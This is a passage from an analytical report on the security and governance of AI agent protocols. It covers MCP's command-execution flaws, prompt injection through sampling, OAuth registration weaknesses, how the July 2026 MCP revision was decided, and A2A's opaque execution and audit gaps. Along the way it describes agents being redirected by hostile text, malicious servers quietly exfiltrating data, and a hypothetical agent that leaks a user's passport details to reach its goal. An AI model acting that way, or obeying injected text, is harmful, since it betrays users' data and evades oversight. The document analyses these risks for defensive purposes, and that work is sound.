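Developers who add their own protection can also get it wrong. The makers of Flowise, a tool for building agents, knew about the risk and permitted only certain commands, but OX got past their filter in a single step. This is a good argument against leaving protection to each project, but it also counts against OX's own proposal for a list of permitted commands. Some ordinary developer tools are designed to run other programs, so a list that includes them permits almost anything.

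### The case for leaving it to the host

Hirschberg mainly argues that a lot of software runs commands from configuration files. Git, the npm package manager and Visual Studio Code do it, and the notebook software Jupyter has launched programs from a nearly identical file since about 2015. For Hirschberg, a vulnerability exists where untrusted input can get into such a file. For instance, nobody objects that Git runs the scripts in a particular folder by design, but a 2024 flaw that let a downloaded project write to that folder was a vulnerability.

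MCP's maintainers take a similar position. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, the SDK does not defend a client against a malicious local server, because that server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". Stdio "is not a sandbox", so anyone who wants isolation has to provide it.

A software developer who builds agent products made the most effective point, commenting under Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* that if the SDK accepted only approved start commands, someone distributing a malicious server could put the harmful code in the server itself. No limit on start commands would have caught a case that Bucknall and colleagues mention, in which an unofficial server for the email service Postmark behaved properly for 15 versions and then began copying users' emails to an outside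 address.

But the comment covers only malicious servers. OX also found legitimate products that let the wrong person choose what to run, and a restriction in the SDK could help in those cases.

| Situation | Would a restriction in the SDK help? | Who else could prevent the harm? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A user installs a malicious server | Very little | The registry that lists it, or the host |
| An online product lets strangers enter a start command | Yes, if the SDK refused by default | The product's developer |
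| An agent rewrites the configuration after reading hostile text | Partly, if the SDK started only verified servers | The host, by asking again after every change |

Six of the ten products in OX's list had a flaw that let input from the user interface reach the start command, as in the middle row. OX's evidence is therefore a better argument for giving developers of online products a safer default than for calling MCP as a whole broken.

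### Responsibility as a design choice

The maintainers' declaration that MCP trusts its configuration also determines who is at fault if something goes wrong. It works as a conduct rule for hosts, although it has no capitalised keyword such as MUST. MCP's consent rules and official registry assign responsibility similarly. Bucknall and colleagues observe that the registry relies on community moderation and has postponed scanning servers' source code to a later version.

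It is sensible to assign such a duty to whoever can prevent the harm most easily. The host's developer knows where the configuration came from, which is information the SDK lacks. On the other hand, a few SDK maintainers can choose a default once, while thousands of developers, many with no security training, would each have to remember the danger. This suggests that SDK maintainers should have a duty to make the risky option explicit, and the host's developer should have a duty to control who can use it.

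The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggested. Hirschberg accepts that AI agents have made an old design more dangerous, because the older tools assumed that a person would review the file before anything ran. Hirschberg prefers the approach of direnv, a developer tool that asks for approval again whenever its file changes, and suggests that MCP could adopt something like it. Hirschberg ranks MCP's current safeguard as middling. Applications such as Claude Desktop and Cursor require approval for each server and a restart, which is more than some common developer tools require.

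### What the fix would have broken

Bucknall and colleagues write that manifest-only execution would have stopped every existing stdio server from starting. A configuration can currently name any program to run. Under the proposal, each server's author would have had to publish a manifest in the required format, and each client's developer would have had to write code to enforce it.

Each author might have little work to do, but nobody can make all of them do it. If, for example, 10,000 local servers were in use and one author in ten had lost interest, the new rule would disable 1,000 servers that work today, and their users would blame the update. In November 2024, when MCP had hardly any servers, the same rule would have caused almost no disruption.

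This objection is much weaker against the flag, because only the products that start servers would need to change, not the existing servers. The flag would offer less protection, though. A code editor has to be able to start whatever server its user chooses, so its developer would probably turn the flag on and leave it on. The flag would be a useful warning for the developer of an online product, who may never have considered the danger. None of the answers attributed to Anthropic addresses the flag separately from the other proposals.

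Nor can compatibility always have been decisive for the maintainers, who in July 2026 made other changes that broke existing code.

### Who could answer for MCP

By January 2026, the question was formally for MCP's maintainers to decide, not Anthropic as a company. Under the project's current policy, a researcher reports a flaw privately to the maintainers of the affected SDK, who check whether other SDKs share it. If the flaw comes from the specification, the SDK maintainers raise it with the specification's maintainers. Neither Anthropic nor the foundation's board has a role in this procedure.

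The distinction between Anthropic and the MCP project was easy to miss. Four months after the transfer, OX's announcement described MCP as "created and maintained by Anthropic". Tom's Hardware noted the transfer but still held Anthropic responsible for maintaining the SDKs. One of MCP's two lead maintainers works for Anthropic, and either of them can veto a change. Anthropic's answer was therefore a good indication of what the project would do, even though it wasn't the project's decision.

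The maintainers do not appear to have published a decision of their own on OX's report. The nearest equivalent is the security policy, whose full version lists intentional behaviours that do not count as vulnerabilities, but it is not a reply to OX's proposals.

The Model Context Protocol project now has a Security Interest Group where people could raise these issues. Anyone may join, and the group holds monthly calls and publishes notes. Its scope includes how clients can verify the programs they start, how to isolate stdio servers, and whether a server that changes after approval needs approving again. The group can't adopt a fix itself, so it passes proposals to the working group or SEP responsible for them. Its page lists no ruling on the OX case.

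Buchanan and Keohane ask for public justification, and a few words from one company, relayed by the critic, fall well short of that. The refusal may have been technically correct, but outsiders can't read the maintainers' reasons or see how they weighed the milder options.

### What has happened since

Responsibility has continued to move towards developers. Nik Kale, who builds agent systems that use MCP, argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (2026) that the July revision shifts security enforcement from the protocol to companies' own endpoints and developers.

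Researchers have also kept finding flaws in what those developers build. In November, Matthews (2026) reported in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that researchers at another security firm, Alt Security, had bypassed authentication checks in a server from Amazon Web Services, which confirmed the flaw in October and recommended an upgrade. Developers had fixed the five vulnerabilities the firm had made public, but had not yet fixed many of the dozens it had disclosed privately.

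Noa Hen, Alt Security's co-founder, attributed the flaws primarily to how developers had implemented MCP, and praised Anthropic for handing the protocol to an independent foundation. Her account supports the view that the protocol is not at fault. But if developers at a company as experienced as Amazon make such mistakes, a rule that relies on every developer's care will fail fairly often. AI also speeds up the search for mistakes. After initial research by people, the team used AI tools, and one researcher said the work then took three days. Attackers can use similar tools, while developers still have to fix each product separately.

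### Client registration

MCP's maintainers made nearly the opposite choice about remote servers. The protocol had required server developers to do a difficult job, and the maintainers changed it so that they no longer had to.

Many remote servers use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. The server's authorisation system must first identify the application. Developers traditionally register each application by hand, but that is impractical when any assistant may connect to any server. In March 2025, MCP therefore recommended Dynamic Client Registration, which lets an application register itself when it connects.

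This meant servers had to accept registrations from unknown applications and handle them safely. Bucknall and colleagues report that many server developers lacked the expertise to do this. In November 2025 the maintainers made Client ID Metadata Documents the preferred method. With this method, an application identifies itself by a web address that holds its description. The maintainers kept the older method as a fallback so that existing software would still work.

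*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live remote servers, 40.55% of which exposed their tools without any authentication. Most of the open servers it examined were tests or demonstrations, but one gave anyone access to more than 5,000 customer records.

They then tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Flaws in dynamic registration affected 96.6% of the servers. Many of the flaws could leak sensitive information or let an attacker take over a user's account.

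Bucknall and colleagues present the 96.6% figure as a finding about servers that implement authorisation, which is a little too broad. Of the 2,428 servers with OAuth, Zhou and colleagues considered only the 1,118 that advertised dynamic registration, because they couldn't automate tests of the others. They also removed duplicates and servers they couldn't test, including 316 behind strict corporate access controls. Those 316 servers may well have been better protected than average. The result is strong evidence that developers struggle with dynamic registration, but only weakly supports conclusions about servers that never offered it.

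The fallback weakens the protection that the new method gives users. A server that still accepts the old kind of registration accepts it from attackers too, even if every honest application has moved to the new one. The maintainers could remove the fallback, but then assistants and servers that support only the old method could no longer connect to newer ones. Dynamic registration was already hard to withdraw after they had recommended it for only eight months.

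### Why early choices last

An insecure default can last a long time, as it did on the web. HTTP, the web's main protocol, became a published standard in 1996 without built-in encryption, and HTTPS, the encrypted version, followed in 2000. Bucknall and colleagues report that half of the most popular websites still used the unencrypted version by default in 2017. HTTPS worked, but certificates cost money and were difficult to set up, and websites that didn't adopt it faced few consequences.

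MCP is similar in that the people who would have to secure it are not always the people an attack would harm. Bucknall and colleagues claim to have shown only that the conditions exist for a security deficit like the early internet's, not that MCP already has one. They also point out that better protocols can't stop attackers from deceiving the AI models.

Some improvements could be adopted gradually. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that MCP's official SDKs could warn users when an agent connects to an unverified server, much as browsers warn about unencrypted sites. Old servers would keep working, and their developers would have a reason to seek verification. The maintainers would first have to define what counts as a verified server.

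## How the July 2026 revision of MCP was decided

On 28 July 2026, MCP's maintainers published the protocol's largest revision since its launch. They deprecated sampling, which let a server ask the user's AI application to run a model, along with the approval rules that protected users during those requests. They also barred servers from sending users questions unprompted. Both changes went through public Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs), so outsiders can check much of who proposed what and why.

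### From proposal to final text

Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* describe the procedure that applied to this revision:

1. The author submits the proposal as a pull request, a public request to add a file to the project's repository, where people can comment on it.
2. A maintainer or core maintainer agrees to sponsor it. A proposal that finds no sponsor within six months becomes dormant.
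3. The sponsor reviews the draft, requests changes in light of the comments, and decides when it is ready for formal review.
4. The core maintainers accept the proposal, reject it or send it back. To accept it they need a working prototype, a clear benefit, and "community support and consensus".
5. Developers complete a reference implementation and, for most technical changes, a conformance test. The sponsor then marks the SEP as final.

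Either lead maintainer can veto the decision. Authors are responsible for building consensus and documenting dissent, and they should answer objections in their rationale. The guidelines set no minimum comment period, although amendments to MCP's governance rules get at least five days.

The maintainers locked the release candidate, a complete draft of the new version, on 21 May. They reserved the ten weeks before the final release for SDK maintainers and client developers to test the changes against real workloads. Anyone could still report a problem, but someone who thought a change was wrong in principle would realistically have had to object before the lock.

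### What users could refuse under sampling

Some servers need a language model, for example to summarise documents they hold. With sampling, the server sent a prompt to the client, the host ran it on the user's model, and the server received the answer. The server's developer therefore didn't need an account with a model provider. The original 2024 MCP text also presented sampling as a way for clients to keep control over which model ran and who could use it.

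The version of the Model Context Protocol dated 25 November 2025 recommended "a human in the loop with the ability to deny sampling requests". It also recommended that applications let users "view and edit prompts before sending" and review the model's response before the server received it. None of these rules was mandatory, because each was worded as a SHOULD. The rules on ordinary tool calls don't give users a comparable right to edit.

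### The case for deprecating it

Van Gent (2026), in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, proposed to retire sampling together with two other features, one for telling servers which folders to work in and one for sending log messages. The proposal, SEP-2577, gives four main reasons for dropping sampling:

- Few clients supported it, although it had been available since November 2024.
- It was complex to implement correctly, because a client needed human approval, a way to select a model, security precautions and support for tool use.
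- Servers that need a model can call a provider's API directly, which gives their developers full control over the model and its settings.
- It gave attackers a route for prompt injection (planting instructions in text that a model reads) and for extracting data.

Van Gent lists human approval first among the things that made sampling complex, so the work of protecting users was part of the case for removing the feature. Dumbris (2026), an outside developer writing three days after the filing, argues in *MCP Is Deprecating Sampling, Roots, and Logging* that every request needed a consent dialog or a policy to handle it, and that most client developers didn't think this was worth the effort for a feature few servers used. Dumbris adds that server developers avoided sampling because so few clients supported it.

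Both accounts treat user approval as a requirement, although it was only a recommendation (a SHOULD). If they are right about developers' motives, the recommendation was enough to put developers off sampling altogether, even though they could have offered it without an approval dialog and not violated any MUST. But neither account provides data on why developers avoided sampling, and the documentation for MCP's official Ruby SDK uses weaker wording, under which clients "can" implement user approval.

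The evidence for low adoption is also thin, though nobody seems to claim that sampling was popular. Van Gent links to a table of which clients support which features but gives no numbers, and a count of clients does not show how many people use each one. Delimarsky (2026) acknowledges in *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* that the project has "no shared telemetry" on adoption.

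The security argument is stronger. Dumbris cites research by Unit 42, a team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, on how a malicious server could use sampling to run up the user's model usage or plant misleading text in the model's context. Removing sampling prevents attacks that rely on it.

### Does a direct call bypass the user?

Suppose a user asks an assistant which of their saved letters still need a reply. The letters, including one from a doctor, are on a document server that needs a model to read them.

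| Step | With sampling | With a direct call to a provider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The assistant calls the server's tool | The user should be able to refuse | The user should be able to refuse |
| The server needs a model to read the letters | The user should be able to read the prompt, edit it or refuse | The server sends the letters to a provider its developer chose |
| The model answers | The user should be able to check the answer before the server gets it | The answer goes straight to the server |

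The recommended replacement therefore removes two of the user's three chances to step in. Sampling would have let the user delete the doctor's letter from the prompt, but with a direct call the user may never learn that a second company received the letter.

A defender of the change could reply that the server already had the letters. It could have sent them to any provider, so the user's refusal never guaranteed that they would stay private. Sampling could also expose more data, since a server could request that context from the user's other MCP servers be included in the prompt. Because few clients supported sampling, few users ever had these choices.

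This reply is convincing for dishonest servers, which had no reason to ask permission anyway, but less so for honest ones. A hobbyist without an account with a model provider had to go through the user's application and whatever approval step it offered. The same hobbyist is now supposed to get an API key and send the data directly to the provider. Few users lose anything today, but servers that rely on models will probably become more common, and the protocol now recommends the design in which users can see less.

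Van Gent could have softened the loss by recommending that servers tell users before sending their data to an outside model. Servers can already ask users about this through elicitation. MCP couldn't have enforced such a rule, but it can't enforce its rule on approving tool calls either. MCP's official list of deprecated features only advises developers to "integrate directly with LLM provider APIs". SEP-2577 concludes in its security section that deprecation introduces no new concerns, but it doesn't discuss where users' data will go or whether they can object.

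The replacement also changes who pays for the model. Under sampling, the model ran on the user's side, but with a direct call the server's developer needs an account with a model provider. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and AWS all sell such access and employ core maintainers. Nothing suggests that this influenced the decision, and their revenue could rise or fall, since users often pay the same companies for their assistants. But people would be expected to declare this kind of interest under a conflict-of-interest policy.

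### When sampling can disappear

Sampling still works for now. According to the documentation for MCP's Python SDK, the standalone sampling method is gone, but a server can put a sampling request inside the new type of reply used to request more input. The same client code handles the request, so an application that already shows an approval dialog can keep doing so.

The maintainers can remove sampling in the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027. The MCP project announced in November that new versions will generally appear on the last Tuesday of March and September, so the earliest likely removal date is 28 September 2027. The core maintainers may also keep sampling much longer.

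According to the release candidate announcement, removing any of the three features would require a separate SEP. But under the final deprecation policy, the core maintainers can remove a feature while preparing a release, without a new public proposal. Anyone who wants to keep sampling's approval rules would need to write a SEP to restore the feature or extend its deadline, and persuade the core maintainers to accept it. The spring 2026 debate may therefore have been the only one the procedure guarantees.

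### A rule that became stricter

The other change, SEP-2260, protects users. The November 2025 version recommended (SHOULD) but did not require that a server's questions relate to something the client had requested, and an optional type of connection allowed unrelated questions. Model Context Protocol's *Require Server requests to be associated with a Client request* (2026) turned the recommendation into a requirement (MUST). A server may now ask for user input, a model's help or a list of folders only while it is handling a request from that client.

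The proposal forbids, for example, a background task that wakes up every 60 seconds and asks the user's model to do something. A user can guess why a question appears while an assistant is booking a table, but would struggle to tell why if it appeared an hour later, and a dishonest server could exploit the confusion. The proposal also requires developers to allow the user unlimited time to answer, so that a connection doesn't time out while the user is thinking.

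This protection has limits. The maintainers say each question now traces back to something users "(or their agent)" started, but a user may not know about a call the agent made. The Ruby SDK also still lets a server send a request without linking it to one from the client, although the developer gets a warning.

Developers had to change almost nothing. The proposal reports that a GitHub search found only one project using the forbidden pattern, a contrived example by the proposal's own author. The change also made developers' work easier, because servers no longer need a permanently open connection to start an exchange. The proposal rejects a softer SHOULD NOT because the remaining ambiguity would have prevented this simplification.

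The engineering benefit explains why this rule became a MUST just as well as concern for users does. Sampling's approval rules, by contrast, added work for developers. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that a conduct rule has a much better chance in MCP when it also simplifies the software.

### Who proposed, commented and voted

The three proposals most relevant here differ in how much independent review they clearly received.

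| | SEP-2260 (server requests) | SEP-2577 (sampling) | SEP-2596 (deprecation policy) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Author | Transports Working Group | Kurtis Van Gent | Den Delimarsky |
| Sponsor | Caitie McCaffrey | Kurtis Van Gent | Den Delimarsky |
| Filed in 2026 | 16 February | 14 April | 17 April |
| Days until the lock on 21 May | 94 | 37 | 34 |
| Alternatives discussed | Three, each with a reason for rejecting it | Moving the features to extensions, or removing them at once | Requiring a SEP for removal, and longer deadlines |
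| Commenters named in the final text | None | None | None, apart from unnamed "large implementers" |
| Vote count in the final text | None | None | None |

Van Gent and Delimarsky each sponsored their own proposal. A sponsor is supposed to review a draft critically, request changes and judge when it is ready, and an author can't do that independently. The guidelines didn't forbid self-sponsorship, and the core maintainers still had to approve both proposals. But Van Gent is one of those core maintainers, and Delimarsky is a lead maintainer with a veto.

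The idea of dropping sampling came from the same group. Van Gent writes that it arose at a recent "core contributor meeting" and links to a public discussion that Delimarsky cites as the record of the Core Maintainers' meeting on 1 April. The Core Maintainers, who would decide on the proposal, had therefore discussed the idea 13 days before the public could comment on the written version.

People had at most 37 days to comment between the proposal's filing and the lock on the text, and possibly fewer, since the core maintainers may have accepted it earlier. That is long enough for a developer who follows the project closely. But in the same time, a privacy organisation would have had to notice a proposal called "Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging", work out that it affected a rule on human approval, and agree on a response.

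SEP-2577's rationale explains why Van Gent preferred gradual deprecation to the alternatives, but it doesn't document any dissent. Perhaps nobody objected. Readers have to search the pull request's comments and the meeting notes to find out who said what. This falls short of the guidelines, under which the rationale should provide evidence of consensus.

The maintainers can keep better records when they choose to. *PR-Based SEP Workflow* (Cooper and Soria Parra, 2025), a proposal to move the SEP process to pull requests, records a vote of eight in favour, none against and none absent, in a poll on the chat service Discord. It dates the vote to both 28 November and "Friday December 28th", but it must have been November, because 28 December 2025 was a Sunday. The record doesn't name the individual voters, though this matters less because all eight voted in favour.

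Technical reasons are the best-documented part of all these decisions. Anyone can read why the Transports Working Group rejected each alternative, or why Delimarsky settled on a minimum of twelve months between deprecation and removal. This record is a strength for throughput legitimacy. Its weakness is that the texts rarely show who disagreed and whether the answer satisfied them.

### "Large implementers" in New York

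MCP's maintainers met in New York on 31 March 2026, two days before a developer conference there. In a proposal for a formal deprecation policy, Delimarsky reports that "large implementers" at the meeting described indefinite support for old versions as "corrosive tech debt", and gives this as one reason for the policy. Delimarsky does not name them or say how many there were.

Their complaint is reasonable, because a company that runs a popular assistant has to maintain code for every old version that some server still uses. Before this policy, the maintainers handled each removal differently, and once removed a feature just one release after adding it. A guaranteed period of at least twelve months is an improvement for small developers too, although the maintainers can shorten it to 90 days if a feature poses an active security risk.

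Delimarsky also cites two online discussions as evidence of public demand. In one, people asked when an old connection method would disappear, and the other was a request to drop an outdated compatibility requirement. The proposal records an objection from the New York meeting that supporting features for so long might burden SDK maintainers. Delimarsky answers that twelve months is the minimum before a feature can be removed, so maintainers don't have to race to meet a deadline.

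All of this evidence concerns the burdens and plans of people who build with MCP. The policy allows deprecation if a feature has a replacement, poses a risk that can't be fixed in place, or has negligible adoption relative to the work of maintaining it. It doesn't require anyone to consider what users would lose. Neither does the standard SEP format, which has sections on compatibility, covering harm to developers, and on security, but none on whether users will have less control. Such a section would have required Van Gent to address the letters example or something like it.

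### Did anyone speak for users?

None of the three proposals names a consumer, privacy or other public-interest organisation. Such groups may still have taken part, since the final texts don't list commenters, but the reasons given in the proposals show no sign of their views.

The Model Context Protocol project quoted 17 people in support of the final release, all of whom held posts at companies. None mentioned sampling. Several welcomed better support for asking users questions, which shows that companies sometimes want what users want, especially when an unwanted deletion would anger a customer.

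The known participants also include someone from outside AAIF's platinum companies. MCP Dev Summit listed Shaun Smith of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a member of the Transports Working Group, which Van Gent leads. MCP's 2026 roadmap states that every working group is open to contributors and encourages newcomers to attend a meeting and introduce themselves. A privacy expert could have joined this way, but taking part would have required regular attendance at technical calls, and a working group can't vote on a SEP.

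When the project introduced SEPs, Model Context Protocol (2025) said the process would ensure that "every major change is well-vetted by the community". If the community means developers, that fairly describes SEP-2260 and plausibly describes SEP-2577. The people whose letters a server reads were not visibly part of that community. Deprecating sampling may well have been right, since sampling allowed attacks and few clients supported it. But the proposal's public record doesn't show anyone weighing the security gain against the loss of a chance to refuse.

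### What the maintainers have changed since

The maintainers have since revised the procedure. The November 2026 version of Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* normally requires a working group to agree to sponsor a proposal before formal review. The sponsor must confirm that the proposal was discussed earlier and link to that discussion. As an exception, the core maintainers can still sponsor their own proposals after consulting the relevant working groups. SEP-2577 would probably have qualified for that exception, since it came out of the core maintainers' meeting.

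MCP's current communication rules also require a written record of every technical decision, including who made it, which options they considered and why they chose the one they did. A Discord discussion heading towards a decision must move to GitHub. If the maintainers follow these rules consistently, outsiders will no longer have to guess how a vote went.

The new release schedule should help outsiders too. Proposals for the version due on 30 March 2027 must be finished about two and a half months earlier, so an organisation that wants to influence that version knows it has until roughly mid-January. The guidelines still set no minimum comment period for individual proposals, so a SEP filed shortly before that deadline could leave critics with less time than SEP-2577 did.

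## A2A: opaque agents and a committee of company seats

If an MCP server sends a user's letters to an outside model, the user may never learn that a second company has them. A2A, the protocol by which agents delegate tasks, accepts such hidden work as a design principle. Version 1.0 of the A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents cooperate "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations", which it calls "opaque execution". A steering committee has the power to keep or change this principle, and as of March 2026, eight companies each held a seat on it.

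### What an agent card contains

An agent that accepts tasks over A2A must publish an agent card, usually at a fixed address on its operator's website. The card gives the agent's name, a description, the addresses where it takes requests, and a list of skills, which are the jobs it is likely to do well. Naming the provider, the organisation behind the agent, is optional, though the web address usually gives a clue to who runs it.

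Version 1.0 added signed cards. The operator leaves out the card's signature field, converts the rest to a standard form and signs it with a private key. A client (the application or agent that hands over the work) rebuilds the same text and uses the matching public key to check the signature. If anyone has altered the card, the check fails.

Under the A2A specification, Agent Cards MAY be signed, and clients SHOULD verify at least one signature before trusting a card. A client that followed this advice strictly could not trust any unsigned card, even though the specification allows them.

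A valid signature shows that the card came from whoever holds the key, but it is not evidence that the card's description of the agent is true. A travel company could sign a card promising that its agent confirms every purchase with the customer, and then run an agent that doesn't.

### One task from start to finish

A client tracks delegated work through the task's state, which has nine possible values. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a developer guide on the foundation's website, groups them into two active states (submitted and working), two interrupted states (input required and auth required), four final states (completed, failed, cancelled and rejected) and one technical placeholder.

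Suppose a user asks an assistant to move a flight from San Francisco to New York one day earlier. A travel company runs the booking agent, and the ticket is non-refundable.

1. The assistant fetches the booking agent's card, finds a skill for changing flights and checks the signature, if there is one.
2. The assistant signs in and sends the request. The booking agent creates a task and starts working. It could also reject the task, either now or later.
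3. Two flights would suit, so the booking agent sets the state to "input required" and asks which one to book. The assistant answers under the same task ID.
4. To make the change, the booking agent has to give up the old ticket for good. It sets the state to "auth required" and attaches a message explaining what it wants permission to do.
5. The assistant passes this on to the user, who approves the change on the travel company's own website.
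6. The booking agent resumes as soon as it has the approval. It needn't wait for the assistant, which may miss this unless it is following the task's updates.
7. The booking agent delivers the new ticket and sets the state to "completed". The task now accepts no further messages, so if the date is wrong the assistant has to start a new one.

The assistant can ask to cancel at any point before the end, but the specification doesn't guarantee that cancellation will succeed.

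### Who has to ask, and who may answer

The rules behind step 4 apply only once an agent has decided to ask its client to obtain permission. The agent MUST then track the work as a task and MUST change the task's state. It MUST also explain what it needs, unless the two sides have settled that some other way. The specification gives human approval "before a destructive action is taken" as an example of something an agent may need, but no rule requires the booking agent to seek it before giving up the ticket.

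A human doesn't have to answer, either. The client may ask "another human, agent, or service", or resolve the request itself. If the assistant is working for another agent, it can pause its own task and pass the question to that agent. The message labels don't show who decided, because the role "user" only means that a message came from the client. A reply marked "user" in step 3 could be the traveller's choice or a guess by the assistant's model.

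MCP recommends that a human be able to deny a tool call but has no message that records the decision. A2A has a visible pause, with no recommendation about when to use it. An auditor can look for the pause in a task's record, but its absence proves little because an agent may also contact a person directly.

The specification also doesn't define what an approval means. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that the specification explicitly leaves open what the permission covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. In the example, the user's click might cover one ticket or every later change to the trip. AGNTCY has an interest in drawing attention to this gap because it promotes identity tools that would fill it. But the specification supports this point, since it leaves each agent to define its own authorisation model.

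A2A's designers seem to have left these matters out on purpose. When Google donated the protocol to the Linux Foundation, it named delegated authority and governance policy among the topics for complementary standards. This is a defensible way to keep a protocol small, but it leaves the decisions to whoever writes those standards. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that Google Cloud and PayPal are extending A2A with the Agent Payments Protocol, which handles payment authorisation for purchases by agents. The rules on what a shopper has agreed to would then be in a separate document from the A2A specification.

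### The case for opacity

According to Ghumare, an A2A client doesn't see the other agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan. The specification lets an operator withhold these details or disclose as much as it likes. But A2A has no standard field for an agent's reasons, and a client can't count on receiving them.

The commercial argument for opacity is that companies would not adopt A2A if they had to reveal how their agents work. A travel company's prompts and pricing rules may be its advantage over competitors, whose agents may be among its clients. A2A's supporters include direct competitors, and they are unlikely to all agree to open their agents to one another.

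Opacity can also protect people. A booking agent's memory may hold many customers' trips and passport numbers. A client that could inspect this memory to check one booking would also see the other customers' data.

Opacity also makes agents easier to connect. The assistant's developer only has to handle cards, messages and task states, and the travel company can replace its model without breaking any clients. If A2A prescribed a format for plans, every developer would have to fit their agent to one idea of how agents work, even though designs change every few months. The foundation says that the main expense in earlier multi-agent systems was the integration between agents.

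People delegate this way all the time. A customer who hires a plumber judges the work by whether the tap still leaks, without knowing what the plumber was thinking.

### What a supervisor cannot see

However, a customer can question a plumber afterwards, and the plumber can't hire a hundred subcontractors in a second. Suppose the booking agent finds a cheaper fare by sending the user's passport details to an unknown reseller's agent. The assistant receives the same A2A task states, "working" and then "completed", as it would if the agent had used the airline's own system. AGNTCY cites two published cases, neither from a production system, to argue that an agent with a legitimate objective can find an illegitimate way to achieve it.

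The Agentic AI Foundation's *agent observability what to track first* recommends a trace that captures every model call and tool call in a run. A company can do this for its own agents, but its trace omits the calls made by other companies' agents unless those companies share their records.

Maintainers of agent infrastructure know about the problem. In October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation's *Maintainer Roundtable at AGNTCon* summarised a discussion in Amsterdam among panellists from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the software company Solo.io. They reported that customers require complete logs, whereas operators of ordinary cloud systems usually keep only a sample. They thought existing monitoring tools could be extended to agents, but left open the harder question of how to meet the need stated in the article's subheading, "Observability needs to capture why an agent acted".

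Forcing agents to disclose their plans would only partly answer it. A plan is text a model has produced, and it may leave out what drove the decision. A record of actions would be better evidence, especially if it shows which tools the agent called and which outside parties received data. The operator could keep this record private and release it to an investigator after a complaint, which would protect most trade secrets.

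A2A only partly provides this. Agents SHOULD provide audit trails for sensitive operations, but the specification doesn't define who may see them. The agent also determines which messages stay in a task's history, so the explanation from step 4 might be gone by the time the user disputes the charge. The maintainers could make audit trails a MUST with little loss of opacity. But a client still couldn't test from outside whether the log existed, and detailed logs create a privacy risk, which is why the specification also recommends that agents minimise the personal information they record.

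### A score of 1 out of 12

The most systematic criticism of what agent protocols leave out comes from Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*. In June they compared five protocols on six functions that they consider necessary for governing a community of agents:

- **Membership:** admitting, removing and assigning roles to participants
- **Deliberation:** structured argument, with challenges and responses
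- **Voting:** combining preferences into a decision
- **Dissent:** keeping minority views in the record of that decision
- **Human escalation:** sending decisions to a person with authority
- **Audit:** tamper-evident logs from which others can reconstruct the process

They drew the list from political and organisational theory, research on multi-agent systems, and AI standards and laws. They then read each protocol's specification and gave two points for each function it fully defines, one for each it partly covers and none for each it lacks. They scored only what the specification contains, not what developers could build on top of it.

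| Protocol | Main purpose | Functions with partial coverage | Score out of 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCP | Access to tools | Audit | 1 |
| A2A | Delegating tasks | Membership | 1 |
| IBM's Agent Communication Protocol | Structured messages between agents | Membership, deliberation | 2 |
| Agent Network Protocol | Routing messages | None | 0 |
| ERC-8004 (built on the Ethereum blockchain) | Trust between agents | Membership, audit | 2 |

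No protocol fully defines any of the six functions. Voting, dissent and human escalation are absent from all five.

The finding on human escalation is the most relevant to conduct rules, but it is open to dispute for A2A. Kang and Diponegoro define the function as "conditions and mechanisms for routing decisions to human authority". For A2A, they consider only that a client might delegate a task to an agent with a human behind it, which they class as mere routing. They don't discuss the states in which a task pauses for input or authorisation. The authorisation pause is a mechanism for reaching a human, although A2A doesn't specify when to use it. The study's criteria award one point to a feature that satisfies part of a definition.

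The audit scores are also debatable. MCP earned its only point because its sessions keep track of a connection and its tools return structured results. A2A earned nothing for its tasks, though their IDs, timestamps and history seem at least comparable. A more consistent rating might give A2A 3 out of 12. A month after the study, MCP's maintainers removed the old session identifiers, which were part of the basis for MCP's point.

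Kang and Diponegoro acknowledge that the "partial" category involves judgement. A difference of a point or two wouldn't change the overall picture, and a narrower version of their finding is well supported: neither MCP nor A2A defines when a decision has to go to a human.

### Do these functions belong in a protocol?

Kang and Diponegoro chose the scoring criteria, which cover functions that A2A's designers weren't trying to build. Their main example is a group of five agents that jointly decide whether a system meets compliance requirements. Such a group may well need votes and a record of dissent, but a traveller and a booking agent don't. Kang and Diponegoro write that existing protocols treat agents as "task workers rather than community participants", and they conclude that the missing functions belong in a new layer above those protocols. The low scores are therefore weaker evidence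 of bad design than they seem.

One way to decide whether a function belongs in a shared protocol is to ask whether the company that wants it can arrange it alone. A company whose five agents vote on compliance can write its own voting rules, and another company may want different ones. But when work crosses company lines, human escalation and audit need the other side's cooperation. The assistant's developer can't make the travel company's agent pause before it gives up a ticket, or make it keep a log, so both companies need a common rule, which a protocol can provide.

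A2A's designers could answer that anyone may add such a rule as an extension. The A2A Project's *Extension and Protocol Binding Governance* lets anyone publish one independently and sets out how the project can host extensions as experimental or official. Kang and Diponegoro consider A2A's extension mechanism the most promising route, but they found no governance extension.

Extensions also give agents more power than clients. An agent can declare an extension mandatory on its card and refuse clients that don't support it. But if a client requests a version of an extension that the agent doesn't support, the agent SHOULD ignore the extension and carry on. This is sensible when the extension sets a citation format, but risky when it sets a rule on human approval. A client can read the card first and go elsewhere if another agent offers the same service with better safeguards.

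### From Google to the foundation

Google settled the main features of this design before it shared control. Version 0.2.1 of the A2A Project's specification, from spring 2025, already listed opacity as an aim and included a procedure for agents that need further credentials during a task. In June 2025 Google donated A2A to the Linux Foundation, with AWS, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as the other founding organisations.

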